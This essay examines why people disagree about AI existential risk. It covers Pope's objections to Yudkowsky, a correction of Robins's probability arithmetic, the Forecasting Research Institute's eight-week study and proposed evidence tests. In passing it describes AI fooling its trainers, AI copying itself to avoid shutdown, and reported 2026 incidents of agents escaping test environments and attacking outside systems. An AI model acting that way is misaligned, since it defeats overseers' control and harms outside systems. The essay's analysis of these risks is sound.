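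Quintin Pope's *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) gives the kind of specific reasons Langosco asked for. Pope, an AI safety researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5%, noted that new ways of making AI more capable have usually worked well with existing ways of making it behave. He expected future advances to cause "ordinary engineering challenges", which researchers could solve as they came up. He also thought that AI systems trained mostly on human writing would be much more like humans than Yudkowsky thinks. Pope could be wrong about all of this, but other people can check his reasons for expecting success by default.

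### Do surprises ever help?

Yudkowsky expects doom in his central scenario and hopes for a "miracle", meaning an event that breaks his model in a helpful way. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), he advised people to prepare for one without knowing what it would be. He thinks his own mistakes are unlikely to produce one. He has compared AI safety to building a rocket for the first time. The builders will certainly be wrong about something, but it would be strange if their mistake made the rocket fly twice as high on half the fuel.

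This argument is convincing for people who have already built the rocket, since a working design depends on many parts and a random error in one of them will usually do damage. It is less convincing for someone estimating in advance how hard it will be to build one. An engineer might notice that the heat of re-entry would destroy a spacecraft but not think of heat-resistant tiles, and so overestimate the difficulty. Yudkowsky is mostly making that kind of estimate, so his mistakes could easily go in either direction.

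The surprises so far have been mixed. Yudkowsky said in the 2021 discussion that he had been very unpleasantly surprised by how simple a system could be and still learn general skills. But it also made him think it more plausible that AI would stay near human level for a while before improving itself rapidly, though he wasn't sure this would help. A commenter on Langosco's post pointed to early AI agents that did much of their reasoning in English that people could read. Five years earlier, people on the same forum would have called that idea insane. This surprise was helpful, but only for as long as the reasoning stays readable and honest.

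### Robins's three answers

Robins's estimates are one example of how much the fallback risk can matter. Liron Shapira, who hosts debates about AI doom, listed eleven claims and argued that anyone who doesn't expect doom must accept at least one of them. They include "AGI isn't coming soon" and "unaligned ASI [artificial superintelligence] will spare us". Robins gave probabilities to most of the claims and combined them in a flowchart.

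In June 2025, his first version gave a 30.63% chance of doom, which he soon revised to 37.5%. He thought this was far too high, so he multiplied it by 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters weren't worried, and by 0.6 because AI developers and governments didn't seem worried either.

0.375 × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 ≈ 0.034

Robins got 3.38% by multiplying a probability of 37.5% by three factors whose product is 0.09. He called them Bayes factors, but a Bayes factor multiplies the odds, not the probability. A probability of 37.5% is odds of 0.6 to 1, and multiplying those by 0.09 gives 0.054 to 1, or about 5.1%. Robins also treated the factors as separate evidence. The superforecasters surely knew that earlier prophecies had failed and that AI companies were pressing ahead, so he probably counted some of the same evidence twice.

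One reader noticed that the three multipliers would have kept the answer below 9% whatever the flowchart's result. Multiplying by 0.09 is equivalent to giving the model a 9% chance of being right and assuming there is no risk if it is wrong. Robins hadn't argued for a fallback risk of zero, and he may not have noticed that he was assuming it.

By August 2026 his model gave 42.22%. He dropped the multipliers for failed prophecies and for developers and governments. He now thought developers might see the danger and carry on anyway, and many had since spoken about it publicly. He still trusted superforecasters more than himself, so he gave them 60% of the weight and his model 40%. In a survey that May and June, the median superforecaster had put the chance of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 0.88%.

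0.4 × 42.22% + 0.6 × 0.88% = 17.42%

Nearly all of the increase came from the new method. The old multipliers would have reduced 42.22% to only 3.8%. Robins had in effect raised the weight on his own model from 9% to 40%, but had barely changed the fallback risk, which was still below 1%. If his fallback had been the 20% that a group of worried experts gave in 2023 instead of the superforecasters' 0.88%, his answer would have been about 29%.

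The result also depends on the averaging method. Robins mentioned that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale. Averaging the log odds with the same weights gives 4.9% instead of 17.4%. The ordinary average makes more sense if either his model or the superforecasters' view is right and he doesn't know which, because then the rule of total probability applies. Robins said that the 60% was largely arbitrary and that he wasn't very confident in the result. He had moved from 3% to 8% during a recorded debate with Shapira.

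### Eight weeks of argument

If people disagree only because they haven't heard each other's reasons, a long discussion should bring their views closer. The Forecasting Research Institute held such a discussion in April and May 2023, after its 2022 tournament had shown how far apart experts and superforecasters were. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results.

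They recruited 22 people who strongly disagreed about the project's main question, whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The eleven concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other people in the effective altruism movement. For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

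| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The discussion may have contributed little even to these small changes, since many participants said they had changed their forecasts for reasons other than the arguments. Misunderstanding is also a weak explanation for the result, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well during the project and afterwards.

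A total of 20% is compatible with a much wider range of fallback risks than a total of 0.12%. A person who says 20% could give the argument a 20% chance of holding and have a fallback risk of 2%, or a 7% chance and a fallback risk of 15%. For a person who says 0.12%, the fallback risk can't be much above 0.12%, and if the argument implies a 90% chance of catastrophe by 2100, its chance of holding can be at most 1 in 750. That is a very confident judgment for people who say they distrust long-range forecasts.

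Their views on timing help explain this. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked what year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. A sceptic can therefore accept much of the argument and still expect almost none of the danger before 2100. The sceptics put the chance of AI causing extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%.

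The groups also started from different default assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes a sudden end to humanity unlikely. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones. For example, many large mammals died out after humans reached new continents. Alexander had contrasted roughly the same two comparisons, and the groups still disagreed about which to use after eight weeks of discussion.

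Rosenberg and colleagues found that the concerned group was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader suggested that this might only reflect the position they were defending, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen. Another replied that this doesn't make the position more likely to be true, and that an argument that fails to persuade people with good forecasting records probably isn't good enough. A third pointed out that the concerned group's own summary began with the claim that *survival* needs many things to go right. On that view, the sceptics were the ones relying on an argument with many steps. Thorstad and Chappell had a similar disagreement about whose starting point should count as the default.

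Readers often misuse the 0.12% figure. Robins cited it in 2025 as the superforecasters' view, but the organisers had picked these forecasters for their scepticism, and the median in the larger 2022 tournament was 0.38%. The definition also covered only extinction and a collapse lasting a million years, so an AI that took all power but left billions of people living comfortably wouldn't count. Peter Wildeford, one of the participants, put the probability of doom in a broader sense at 20 to 30%, but that of literal extinction at under 5%.

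### Observations that could settle it

The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down without human help. Sceptics unmoved by theory said a real demonstration would worry them. The concerned group would worry somewhat less if several more years of progress produced no such demonstration. But for the median pair of participants, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to one of the top questions to narrow the 22.7-point gap between their forecasts by only about 1.2 points. Questions about AI's near-term effects on the economy and its progress in most skills mattered even less.

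Good behaviour by today's models is a poor test because, like the events of 2025, it is consistent with both success by default and failure by default. Pope and Yudkowsky both expect it, Yudkowsky because he thinks training will seem to work until an AI is clever enough to fool the people training it.

A better test is whether a safety method still works when researchers apply it to a much more capable model. Suppose a method has an 80% chance of surviving each such step if AI safety succeeds by default, and a 40% chance if it fails by default. Someone who starts at 50–50 should become 89% confident in success by default if the method survives three steps, or 96% confident in failure by default if it fails all three. Both sides would have to agree beforehand on what counts as surviving, and the results would be most informative for models able to deceive their testers.

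Researchers could also record each time something about AI surprised them, and whether it made safety easier or harder. If Langosco is right that almost all surprises are bad, most of them should soon be recorded as making safety harder. Someone other than the forecasters would have to classify them, because a pessimist and an optimist can interpret the same event in opposite ways.

The AI incidents of 2026 show how easily that happens. Robins describes agents breaking out of test environments and attacking outside systems, and OpenAI and Anthropic admitting that they couldn't prevent it. He still raised his estimate of the chance that people would catch and stop a dangerous AGI, from 20% to 30%, because the dangers had appeared gradually and companies and governments had started to respond. A pessimist could count each incident as a failure of control. The two readings lead to different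 predictions for the next few years. If the fixes work, escapes should become rarer even as the models become more capable, but if safety fails by default, each fix should be followed by a new kind of escape.
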